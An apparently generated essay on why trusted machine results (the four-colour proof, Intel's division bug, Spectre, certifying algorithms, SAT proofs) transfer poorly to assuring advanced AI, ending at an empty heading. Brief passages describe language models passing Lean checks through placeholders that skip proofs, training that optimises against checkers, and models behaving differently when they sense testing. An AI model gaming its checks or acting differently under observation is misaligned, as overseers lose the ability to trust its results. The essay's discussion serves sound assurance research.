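# Where precedents of trusted machine results fail to transfer to assuring advanced AI

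## Why machine results came to be trusted, and what assuring an AI system asks for

Computers now produce results that people rely on and cannot check by hand. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs contain more cases than anyone could read in a lifetime, chip designers depend on programs that verify arithmetic circuits, and Go players defer to engines that outplay them. Developers and regulators of advanced AI also want good grounds for believing that a system will behave acceptably, even though nobody can follow its workings in detail. The grounds in the older cases differ a good deal, and some depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Most of those conditions appear in the first famous case, the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

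### The proof of 1976

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a graduate student, John Koch, and a great deal of computer time.

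They kept Kempe's outline. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at every meeting point. Euler's formula (countries plus meeting points equals borders plus two) then gives an average of 6 − 12/F borders per country, where F is the number of countries. This is always below six, so every such map must contain countries with five borders or fewer. They looked for a contradiction in the arrangements around those countries.

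The rest of the proof uses two ideas. A cluster of countries is *reducible* if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the cluster, perhaps after some swapping of colours. The smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a reducible cluster, because removing the cluster would leave a smaller map that four colours are enough for, and that colouring would extend to the whole map. A list of clusters is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable list made up entirely of reducible clusters therefore proves the theorem.

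*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts how people did one half of this work and a computer did the other. Appel and Haken showed by hand that their list was unavoidable. Their method gives each country with k borders the number 6 − k, and by Euler's formula these numbers add up to 12. Fixed rules then shift the numbers between countries without changing the total. If a map contained none of the listed clusters, every country would end at zero or below, which is impossible because the total is 12. The final version had 487 rules and about 10,000 neighbourhoods to inspect.

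The computer tested some 2,000 clusters for reducibility, which means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each one. The number of essentially different colourings rises from 31 for a ring of six countries to 199,291 for a ring of fourteen. The work took about 1,200 hours of machine time. The team estimated that a person working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the output for just one of the harder clusters.

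### What the objectors doubted

Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer to polite applause. Many mathematicians there were uneasy about the computer, and some seem to have hoped for an error in the printouts. Appel later recalled that the audience at another early talk, at Berkeley, split by age. People over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. Secco and Pereira (2017) retell the story in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, their study of the philosophical dispute.

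The younger listeners, who distrusted the pages worked out by hand, had the better instinct. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking those pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors, all of which the team repaired. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas returned to the problem in the 1990s, they worried more about the half done by hand than the half done by computer, because nobody had independently checked all of it. They gave up reading it after a week and spent a year on their own proof, which used 633 clusters and 32 rules. A computer did both halves of the new proof, and anyone could rerun it at home in a few hours.

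Other critics accepted the theorem but disliked the proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that it didn't explain why the theorem should be true and made the result look like a "monstrous coincidence". Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought the controversy was about the wish to understand why the theorem is true and had little to do with correctness. That wish has lasted, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports a further proof that brought new insight into graphs. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) mentions experts who still hope for a short proof.

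In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the most influential objection to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. On the traditional view, a proof convinces its readers, who can survey it and can in principle formalise it. Tymoczko argued that no one can survey the four-colour proof, because going through the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime. Belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on the belief that the machine worked properly, which comes from experience with machines. He concluded that the proof had introduced experiment into mathematics, and with it the risk of experimental error.

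Secco and Pereira describe the replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, and that a proof too hard for one reader to follow is still the same kind of thing. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that long calculations had always been partly empirical, whoever carried them out. Swart (1980) argued that we can reasonably regard all mathematical truths as knowable without experience, however people arrive at them. Dag Prawitz later conceded Tymoczko's point about experience but denied that it lowers confidence, because a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

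Prawitz's answer seems the most useful for deciding whether to rely on a machine, because it separates the kind of knowledge a result gives from how likely the result is to be wrong. People making that decision mostly need to know the chance of error. Appel's own defence was similarly practical. A reader who still had doubts could write and run a program for the same calculation.

### What a formal proof left to trust

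Writing a second program is a much better check on a result than rerunning the original. Georges Gonthier, a French computer scientist, points out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code on the same input again cannot reveal programmer mistakes, the most common cause of "computer" error. In 2000 he began trying to rule out such mistakes in part of the Robertson team's code by proving mathematically that the code did what it should. He succeeded, but this raised a new doubt about whether the statement of what the code should do was itself right. He concluded that the only way to settle this was to formalise the entire theorem, a job finished in 2005.

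The tool was a proof assistant, software in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Harrison (2008) describes such a language as one that permits only a fixed set of steps, so that checking becomes purely mechanical. Gonthier used Coq, now called Rocq, and the formal proof runs to about 60,000 lines. According to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, a sceptical reader needs to study only about 200 of them, the ones that define the real numbers, maps, regions and colourings.

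Those 200 lines are the *specification*, an exact statement of what a result or system must satisfy to count as correct. An order for a door 80 centimetres wide and 200 high is a specification, but an order for a nice door is too vague to be one. Small slips in a specification can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, four colours are no longer enough for every map if a "region" may consist of two separate pieces, as countries with exclaves do, or if regions that touch only at a corner count as neighbours. A formal proof doesn't show that the definitions are right, so a person has to read these lines.

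Coq handles the rest as a *checker*, a program that decides whether a result meets its specification without having to find the result. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Inside a proof assistant, a small part called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof, however the proof was found. The soundness of the whole system depends on the kernel, so people can focus their scrutiny there, and designers keep it short to make this easier. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, as *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* notes, and people have gone through it by hand. The kernel of Lean, the proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, has about 5,000.

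A formal proof still requires some trust. The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work correctly for its result to be valid. Gonthier's list includes the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq, as well as the definitions. None of the software on it was special to the four-colour theorem, and other people test all of it daily on unrelated work. The formal proof therefore kept the empirical element that Tymoczko had found, but moved it from custom code that few people had examined to general tools that many people use.

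### Four questions

The history suggests four things to ask of any machine result that people cannot check for themselves:

1. Is there an exact specification?
2. Is there a checker simpler than the producer?
3. Is anything optimising against the checker?
4. Can other people reproduce the evidence?

The four-colour theorem has had an exact specification since 2005, which is less common than it sounds, even in mathematics. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a review of ten results that OpenAI published in August, stresses that a successful check in Lean establishes the statement as encoded, relative to the kernel, definitions, imported results and axioms. Someone still has to compare the encoded statement with the theorem described in the announcement.

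A simple checker matters because it makes the producer's quality irrelevant. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it came from an expert, an unreliable amateur or a language model. Without such a checker, people have to examine the producer instead.

Optimising against a checker means searching for whatever passes, whether or not it is right. Appel and Haken were not doing this in 1976. They asked their journal for the best referees in the world and told the editor that they wanted to know of any error as much as anyone else did. Developers of language models that write proofs, however, may train or select the models for passing the check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs by one model, all of which Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. This particular problem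 is easy to fix because mathematicians know exactly which assumptions they allow. Lean can list the assumptions behind each theorem, and careful projects now routinely inspect that list.

Repeating computations has long caught mistakes in this field. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found a configuration that would have proved the four-colour theorem if it was reducible. Heinrich Heesch, the mathematician whose methods Appel and Haken later built on, recognised it as one already listed as reducible. Shimamoto asked for a fresh test anyway. After 26 hours the test came back negative, and the proof failed.

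Reproducing a result gives stronger evidence when the second attempt does not share the faults of the first. This is the reason for *diversity*, the use of several separately built systems in the hope that they will not fail on the same input. Two shop assistants who count the day's takings separately will catch most of each other's slips, but a forged banknote may fool them both, which is a *common failure*. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) uses diversity. A Python program and a Lean program each computed the same lists of numbers, and they had to agree on all 3,524 portions of the search before the result was accepted.

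### Trusting an output and trusting a producer

All of this concerns a single finished proof, which does not change when someone inspects it. Once a sound checker has passed the proof against the right specification, no further assurance is needed, including any judgment about how Appel's program would have done on another theorem.

Trusting a system that produces outputs requires more than trusting one of its outputs. Let f be the system, x an input, and P(x, y) the statement "y is an acceptable response to x". Trusting one output requires P(x, f(x)) for a single known x, while trusting the system requires it for every x the system will meet in use, including inputs nobody has thought of yet.

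People sometimes prove the larger claim. In the four-colour formalisation, Gonthier proved that whenever the program for testing clusters returns "reducible", the cluster is reducible, and the proof covers every possible cluster. He could prove this because the program was ordinary code, written to a known method, and "reducible" has an exact definition.

Where no such proof is available, people usually rely on a *track record*, which is past performance used as evidence of future performance. A bus that has come on time every weekday for ten years will probably come on time next Tuesday, but its record is weak evidence about the first day of a new route. A track record is weaker evidence when future conditions differ from past ones, as they often do for a machine that people keep putting to new uses.

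*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, and the work of establishing that confidence. People ride lifts without worrying because engineers have calculated the load on the cables and inspectors check the lifts every year. A *safety case* presents reasons like these as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the operator of a fairground ride might argue that it is safe for riders above a certain height in winds below a certain speed, and attach the test results for the restraints. The argument applies only to the stated use.

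Assuring an AI system mostly requires trust in the system that produces the results. A company that releases a language model cannot review its answers in advance, and an AI agent that sends messages or changes files may have done the damage before anyone looks. Safety arguments for current models are therefore claims about how a model will act in situations that its testers could only sample. Unlike a proof, a model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, which makes its test results weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

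A checker can sometimes reduce the larger problem to the smaller one. If a fast and reliable test for P exists, an operator can run it on every output and discard the failures, so the producer doesn't need to be reliable. This works for proofs, but less well when discarding an output is itself dangerous, as it would be for a control system in flight, and not at all when nobody can write the test.

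### Two starting positions

Optimists think the precedents offer a method for trusting results that people cannot follow. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that mathematicians already rely on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not rely on some software as well. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further by describing a project in which no human reviews any proof, and trust rests on the kernel and the statement, never on the model that wrote the proof. On this view, the opacity of AI systems is a smaller obstacle than it looks, and engineers should write down as much of "acceptable behaviour" as they can, make the system deliver results that a simple checker can test, and extend the method step by step. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) attempts this, using proofs in Rocq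 to show that certain controls hold for every program run under them, provided that the running software matches the formal model.

Sceptics reply that the precedents worked only because of conditions that AI lacks. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have made part of this case since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument against OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker, and what use a proof is if nobody can read it. Their example for definitions is Euler's formula, which the four-colour proof depends on. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame and for a cube with a cavity inside, and mathematicians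 took about a century to say precisely which solids it covers.

Parts of their polemic overstate the case. Gonthier's proof is a counterexample to their prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. They are right that checking the checkers leads to a regress, since every tool runs on other tools, but a trusted base that thousands of people use daily is much better than one that nobody has examined.

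The point about definitions is harder to answer, and it matters more for AI than for mathematics. Gonthier needed about 200 lines to say what the four-colour theorem means. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for "this assistant will not harm the people who use it", and it is not clear that anyone could. Assurance has never required a complete specification, since people ride in lifts and aircraft without one for "safe". But an AI system, unlike a lift, may find ways to pass inspection without being safe. How much of the older trust carries over to AI therefore depends on how much of the wanted behaviour people can state exactly, and on whether the system's training works against the checks on the rest.

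## Intel's division error and the verification of arithmetic circuits

People can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit should do. Every division has one correct answer, and since 1985 the IEEE 754 standard has specified how processors should round it. But in 1993 Intel began selling a processor that divided some numbers wrongly. Two Intel engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), recall that proving arithmetic circuits correct has been a focus at the company since the error became public in 1994.

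### Five wrong cells in a table

The processor was the Pentium, and it had a new method of division. Ordinary binary long division gives one bit of the answer per step. The Pentium's method, called SRT, works in base four and gives two. At each step the circuit looks up the next digit in a table, using only the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder. The digit can be slightly wrong, because a later negative digit can correct it. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip under a microscope, gives an example in ordinary decimals. Someone who picks 3 as the first digit of 29 can follow it with −1, since 3 × 10 − 1 is 29.

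This tolerance is limited because the Pentium's digits run from −2 to 2, so the digits after the current one can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. For a remainder p and divisor d, a digit q is therefore safe only when p/d is within 2/3 of q. The digit 2 works for values of p/d from 4/3 to 8/3, and the digit 0 for values from −2/3 to 2/3. If the table gives 0 when the right digit is 2, the later digits can't correct the error.

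The table had 2,048 cells, and five that should have held a 2 held a 0. Intel blamed a script that dropped a few entries while copying the table onto the chip. The microscope study found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Their pattern fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. The designers seem to have set the upper edge of the region of 2s slightly too low and left everything above it at zero.

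The best-known wrong division, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, comes from Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the Pentium's division method from its errors. The correct answer begins 1.333820449136 (Nicely, 2011), but in a newsgroup discussion with Coe (1994), one Pentium owner reported 1.333739068902. Multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835, but in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* Coe got 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

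Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found the error while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers and brought it to public attention in October 1994. Intel's engineers had already found it that May. Earlier tests had missed it because only about one random division in 9 billion reaches a bad cell. A designer who believed those cells were out of reach would also have had no reason to test them.

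Intel calculated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. In December Intel offered everyone a new chip, at a cost of $475 million. The microscope study mostly supports Intel's assessment of the risk, and found only one person, Nicely, who noticed the error in real use. But the same division went wrong every time on every faulty chip, so any owner could see the error at home. One of the Pentium's engineers thought this was why the outcry grew so large.

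### One rounding rule in full

IEEE 754 is exact enough to settle any dispute about such a result. Its 64-bit format stores numbers with 53 significant bits, so most quotients fall between two numbers that the format can hold. In the default mode, the rule for dividing a by b, where b is not zero, runs as follows:

- Take the exact quotient a/b, as if there were no limit on the number of digits.
- If its size is 2^1024 − 2^970 or more, return infinity with the sign of the quotient.
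- Otherwise return the number z, among all the finite numbers in the format, that makes |z − a/b| smallest.
- If two numbers are equally close, return the one whose last significant bit is 0.

Ties are easier to see in addition, which follows the same rule. The 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, and above 16,777,216 it can hold only even numbers. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls exactly between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the processor must return 16,777,216 because the last of its 24 significant bits is 0. If we add 3 instead, the tie is between 16,777,218 and 16,777,220, and the processor must return 16,777,220 for the same reason.

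Other clauses cover division by zero, the sign of a zero result and the warning flags. For a quotient between 1 and 2, the rule allows an error of at most 2^−53, or about 0.0000000000000001. The Pentium's error in Coe's division was more than 700 billion times as large.

### Proof in place of testing

No amount of testing can cover this rule, because an operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. Before a chip exists, engineers also have to test a simulation of it, which runs extremely slowly. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues calculate in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that all the simulation of the whole chip on a large server farm was equivalent to running the real chip for a few minutes.

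Intel's main alternative is *symbolic simulation*. An ordinary simulation sets each input bit to 0 or 1. A symbolic one uses a variable for each bit and works out every output as a formula, so one run covers every possible input. The engineers then check that the formula agrees with the specification. The formulas for division grow too large, so the engineers split the operation into steps and prove that each step preserves an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout. In a divider like the Pentium's, one invariant is that p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. The proof must cover every table cell that the circuit can reach, so it would fail if one of those cells held a 0 instead of a 2, however rarely the circuit used that cell.

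The rounding rule also refers to real numbers, which circuits do not contain. Harrison (1999) explains in *Formal Verification In Industry (II)* that this part needs a more general mathematical tool, and that Intel was using the proof assistant HOL Light. He reports in his later slides, *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic*, that formal verification found "many high-quality bugs" in the Pentium 4 and had become standard practice for floating-point circuits.

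For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues went further and made proof the main check on the whole execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the computing. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 different basic operations. The team still used simulation early on, but dropped the usual later stage, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random tests until they have covered most of them. The proofs took about twenty person-years, an effort comparable to that of testing.

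Three bugs in the cluster got through to the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the full chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. The team traced two of the five to proofs it had not finished in time and the other three to wrong specifications. One of those three was a common kind of failure. The circuit and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and both lacked the same intended change, so they agreed and the proof went through.

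A proof about one part of a chip has to assume something about the signals that arrive from the other parts. The engineers turned each of these assumptions into a small test, ran the tests during simulations of the whole chip, and had to correct many of the assumptions as a result.

### Secrets that leaked through timing

These proofs concern the values a processor computes, not how long it takes to compute them. In 2018, Kocher, Horn and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* that this timing could reveal secrets.

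Processors save time by predicting which way a program will go and working ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work and restores its earlier state, but the work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Designers had assumed that working ahead was safe because the final results are right.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed. The next request points outside the list, to a secret byte. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive from slow memory, it works ahead, reads the secret byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 other locations to load. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor undoes the work, but the loaded location stays in the cache.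 The attacker times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the location that reads fastest reveals the byte's value. An unoptimised version of the attack read about 10 kilobytes a second, with an error rate below 0.01%.

The attack worked on every processor the team tested that had this feature, including designs from Intel, AMD and ARM. No single component was faulty. A proof that each instruction gave the right value could have been valid for all these chips despite the attack, because the specification did not cover timing. Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets, which define what a processor must do for software, should also define what information it may leak.

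Researchers have since written requirements of this kind. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes them as contracts between software and hardware. For example, if a program takes certain precautions, such as never using a secret to decide which memory address to read, then an observer must see the same thing whatever the secret is. The older methods became useful again once there was a requirement to check against. Bar Kama and Kaivola applied symbolic simulation to Intel's execution cluster and found possible leaks that nobody had known about.

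A contract still covers only the observations its writers list. In the 2024 paper, these are the addresses sent to memory and when each instruction finishes. Power consumption is not on the list, though attackers have used it to extract keys since the 1990s. Kocher and colleagues had warned that virtually any observable effect could carry a secret.

### Single chips that miscompute

A proof about a design also does not show that each manufactured chip matches it. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju 2021) describes processor cores at Google that had passed factory tests but sometimes gave wrong results, often with no other sign of trouble. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. At Meta, one faulty machine occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, and a database lost files.

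The first reports gave only rough rates. Google mentioned a few bad cores per several thousand machines, and Meta hundreds of bad processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found silent data corruption in 361 per million. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate about 1,000 per million for Google's chips. They also estimate that about 5,000 per million have some defect that the factory's tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. *ITHICA*, by Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), gives the newest figure for data centres in general, which is again roughly one chip in a thousand. Tests have improved but still miss some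 faults, so the higher numbers need not mean that chips are getting worse.

These faults are much harder to reproduce than the Pentium's. Vavelidou and colleagues found that a defective chip can produce different results for the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else the chip is doing. Only one of the 100 defective servers they analysed failed when they tested a single instruction by itself.

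Defective chips also affect large AI training runs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's training clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, and only a quarter of the cases were found before the chips went into service. The team found the bad chips by running two copies of the training job on the same data and looking for the first difference between them. Before doing this, they had to make the training exactly repeatable, because ordinary runs also differ for harmless reasons.

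A second chip of the same model is a good check against a manufacturing defect, which it is unlikely to share, but no use against a design error. Nicely tried three Pentiums and all of them gave the wrong answer, while older computers with a different divider gave the right one.

### What a trained network lacks

Intel's engineers had a written standard, a fixed design and a circuit that could not try to pass their tests. No written standard covers most of what a trained neural network should do, although people can state some requirements exactly, such as which files an AI agent may change.

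Once training stops, a network is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, as definite as any circuit. But engineers chose the training method, and the training produced the numbers. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues needed an invariant with about 800 parts, and people found those parts by understanding what the circuit was for, often with help from its designers. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large network, so it is hard to see how to divide a proof about it into steps. Intel could also reuse much of this work for the next processor, whereas retraining a network may change all its numbers.

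The biggest difference may be that a divider circuit cannot detect that it is being tested, and nothing adjusts its transistors to improve its score. Training adjusts a network to score well on whatever its developers measure, including any mistakes in the measure. Spectre shows how much harm a gap in a specification can do once someone searches for it. Outsiders did the searching for processors, but a network's training process can itself find such a gap.

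Intel's proofs show that a circuit's output equals the output its specification requires. For a neural network, we can write down what the network computes but usually not a specification of what it should compute, so a proof about a design has no direct counterpart when behaviour is learned. Engineers could prove that a chip performs every multiplication in a language model exactly as IEEE 754 requires, and the proof would still hold if the model gave dangerous medical advice.

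Researchers do prove narrower facts about neural networks, for example that an image classifier will give a picture the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. That requirement is exact, but it only compares the network's labels with each other. If the label for the original picture is wrong, the proof guarantees the same wrong label for every picture within that limit.

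## Certifying algorithms: programs that prove each answer

Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of work, even when people understand the program. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* mentions a 1,000-line compiler optimisation that needed 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of an expert's work. It takes less work to leave the program unproved and have it provide evidence with every answer. This also works for programs that nobody could prove correct, so researchers have started to apply it to neural networks.

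### An answer and its certificate

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a *certificate* w, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. The standard survey, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), *Certifying Algorithms*, writes the checker's test as W(x, y, w) and requires that

- for every x, y and w, if W(x, y, w) holds, then y is a correct answer for x.

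The test must also be easy to carry out, and the statement above must have a simple proof. These two conditions are informal, but they rule out some useless certificates. A program could output a complete record of its run, which is easy to check, but showing that the record proves the answer would require proving the program correct. The checker could also solve the whole problem again, but it would then be as complicated as the program.

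The survey's first example is two-colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and it is two-colourable if we can paint each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. Given a graph with five points and the lines A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E, the program returns the answer "yes" and a colouring in which A and D are red and B, C and E are green. The checker goes through the five lines and confirms that each joins a red point to a green one.

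With the line C–E added, the program paints A red and its neighbours B and C green. From B it paints D red, and from C it paints E red. The line D–E now has two red ends, so the program traces both ends back to A, D through B and E through C. These two paths and D–E form the five-line loop D–B–A–C–E–D. Colours must alternate around a loop, so after five steps D would have to be both red and green. The program answers "no" and returns the loop. The checker only has to confirm that the five lines exist, that they form a loop and that five is odd.

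A theorem guarantees that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop, so the program can always find a certificate. The user doesn't need to know this theorem, because an odd loop proves that its graph has no two-colouring, whether or not other such graphs contain one.

Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a program assigns nurses to shifts, with at most one nurse per shift and one shift per nurse, and fills five shifts. It also lists five names, each a nurse or a shift, such that every permitted pairing includes at least one name on the list. No plan can then fill more than five shifts, because each pairing needs a name from the list and no name can appear in two pairings of the same plan. Finding the best plan takes a clever algorithm, but a hospital manager could check the list by hand.

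### The bug in LEDA

In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi described "casting out nines", a partial check on multiplication that German schools still taught in the twentieth century. Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) began the modern theory of program checkers. Their checkers mostly deal with ordinary programs, which supply no certificate. Such a checker can run the program on other inputs and compare the results. Because it makes random choices, it gives high confidence instead of certainty.

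McConnell and colleagues describe an even earlier random check, which Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two large matrices A and B, whose entries are zeros and ones with arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the two results differ with a probability of at least one half, so the chance that twenty independent tries all miss the error is less than one in a million.

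A bug led Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher to certificates. In 1991 they added a test to LEDA, their widely used library of algorithms, for whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was well known and correct, but their code contained a mistake that took them some days to find. Users had accepted a "no" without proof partly because of the algorithm's reputation.

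The repaired program justified its answer whether or not the graph was planar. For a planar graph, it returned the order of the lines around each point. The checker used this order to count the regions of the drawing, then tested whether the count satisfied Euler's formula. For a non-planar graph, the program returned one of two patterns that cannot be drawn without lines crossing, such as five points all joined to each other. The planarity program had about 900 lines of code, and its checkers had 130.

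According to Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, LEDA adopted certificates as a design principle in 1995, and the name "certifying algorithm" dates from 2003. In another lecture, he says he does not like being at the mercy of software, "not even for programs written by myself".

### Proofs of 200 terabytes

The largest certificates come from SAT solvers, programs that take a formula built from true-or-false variables and decide whether some choice of values makes it true. If such values exist, they are the certificate, but if none exist, the solver has to supply a proof. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) reports that supplying these proofs has been common practice since 2013, and that SAT competitions require it. Without a proof, users have to rely on the solver's reputation and how well its developers tested it.

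A small formula shows how such a proof works. Take four conditions on two variables:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The proof begins with the line "a". The checker tests this line by assuming that a is false. The first condition then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, so a must be true. But if a is true, the last two conditions also force b to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution. The checker only follows forced consequences, while the solver had to find which lines to write. The usual format, DRAT, also allows lines that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable.

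In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used this method on a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. The question was whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way but those up to 7,825 cannot.

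Checking a valid split up to 7,824 takes a second. No valid split extends to 7,825, because in every valid split up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot go in either group. Anyone can check these sums, but proving that they rule out every valid split required a massive search. The team divided the problem into a million parts and used about 35,000 processor-hours. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

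They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Checking was therefore not much quicker than solving, but it had the advantage of using a far simpler program. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) used a formally verified checker on a rebuilt version of the proof, which took 2,608 processor-days, longer than the original search. *Schur Number Five* (2017) settled another colouring problem with a proof of two petabytes, ten times the size of the earlier full proof, and a formally verified checker took about 36 processor-years to check it.

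All these proofs concern a formula, and someone has to check that the formula matches the original question. For the Pythagorean triples, the formula was written by a 19-line program, which is short enough for a person to read. More complicated problems need more care. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) describes a second, independently designed encoder that rebuilt the formulas from the definitions. The paper also lists what checks each component of the proof, and acknowledges that the certificate checkers are not formally verified. In *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), formally verified checkers confirmed the results of two solvers. For one solver, checking took less time and memory than solving.

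### What resists certification

These proofs are long because a "no" answer has to rule out every possible choice of values. An odd loop is enough to prove that two colours won't work, but nobody knows a kind of certificate for three colours that is always short. If every unsolvable formula had a short proof, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most experts doubt. Mathematicians have shown that some formulas have only exponentially long proofs in the basic proof system behind SAT solvers. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) points out that the same limits apply to the solvers' running time, although stronger proof systems can shorten some of the proofs.

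Some colleagues of McConnell and Mehlhorn suggested that only short certificates should count. The survey rejects this because long certificates have been useful in practice, and the SAT results support that view. But a method that needs petabytes to certify the answer to one question about whole numbers will not work for every claim about all inputs.

Randomness causes a different problem. A *Monte Carlo algorithm* runs for a limited time and gives the right answer with a probability of, say, at least 3/4, but offers no sign of whether it has succeeded. Mehlhorn argues that such algorithms resist certification:

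1. Suppose that an equally fast version also returned certificates, and that a fast checker without random choices could test them.
2. We could then run the program, check the certificate, and start again whenever the check failed.
3. This would need at most 4/3 attempts on average, and the answer we finally accepted would always be right.

We would then have an always-correct algorithm of about the same speed, and for some problems nobody has found one. Finding certificates for these problems would therefore be at least as hard as finding such an algorithm, though this doesn't prove that the certificates are impossible. A checker that is allowed a small chance of error, like the one for matrices, avoids this difficulty.

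Language models that choose their words at random are Monte Carlo algorithms in a loose sense, and for them the same reasoning can be encouraging. If a model writes a valid formal proof once in a hundred attempts, an operator can run it until a proof passes the checker, which takes a hundred attempts on average. The accepted proof is as good as any other. If no checker exists, the operator is left with a model that is wrong 99 times out of 100.

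McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying with almost no loss of speed, provided that someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program's text, that proof and a record of the run. They admit that this construction is artificial. It does not help with a large neural network, because nobody has a formal proof that such a network is correct.

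Finally, a certificate may depend on an assumption about the input. To show that a name is missing from an alphabetical list, a program can point to the two neighbouring entries that the name would fall between. If the list is out of order, the name may be somewhere else. The certificate therefore proves only that the name is missing or the list is unsorted, and checking that the list is sorted would take far longer than the search.

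### A learned controller with a certificate

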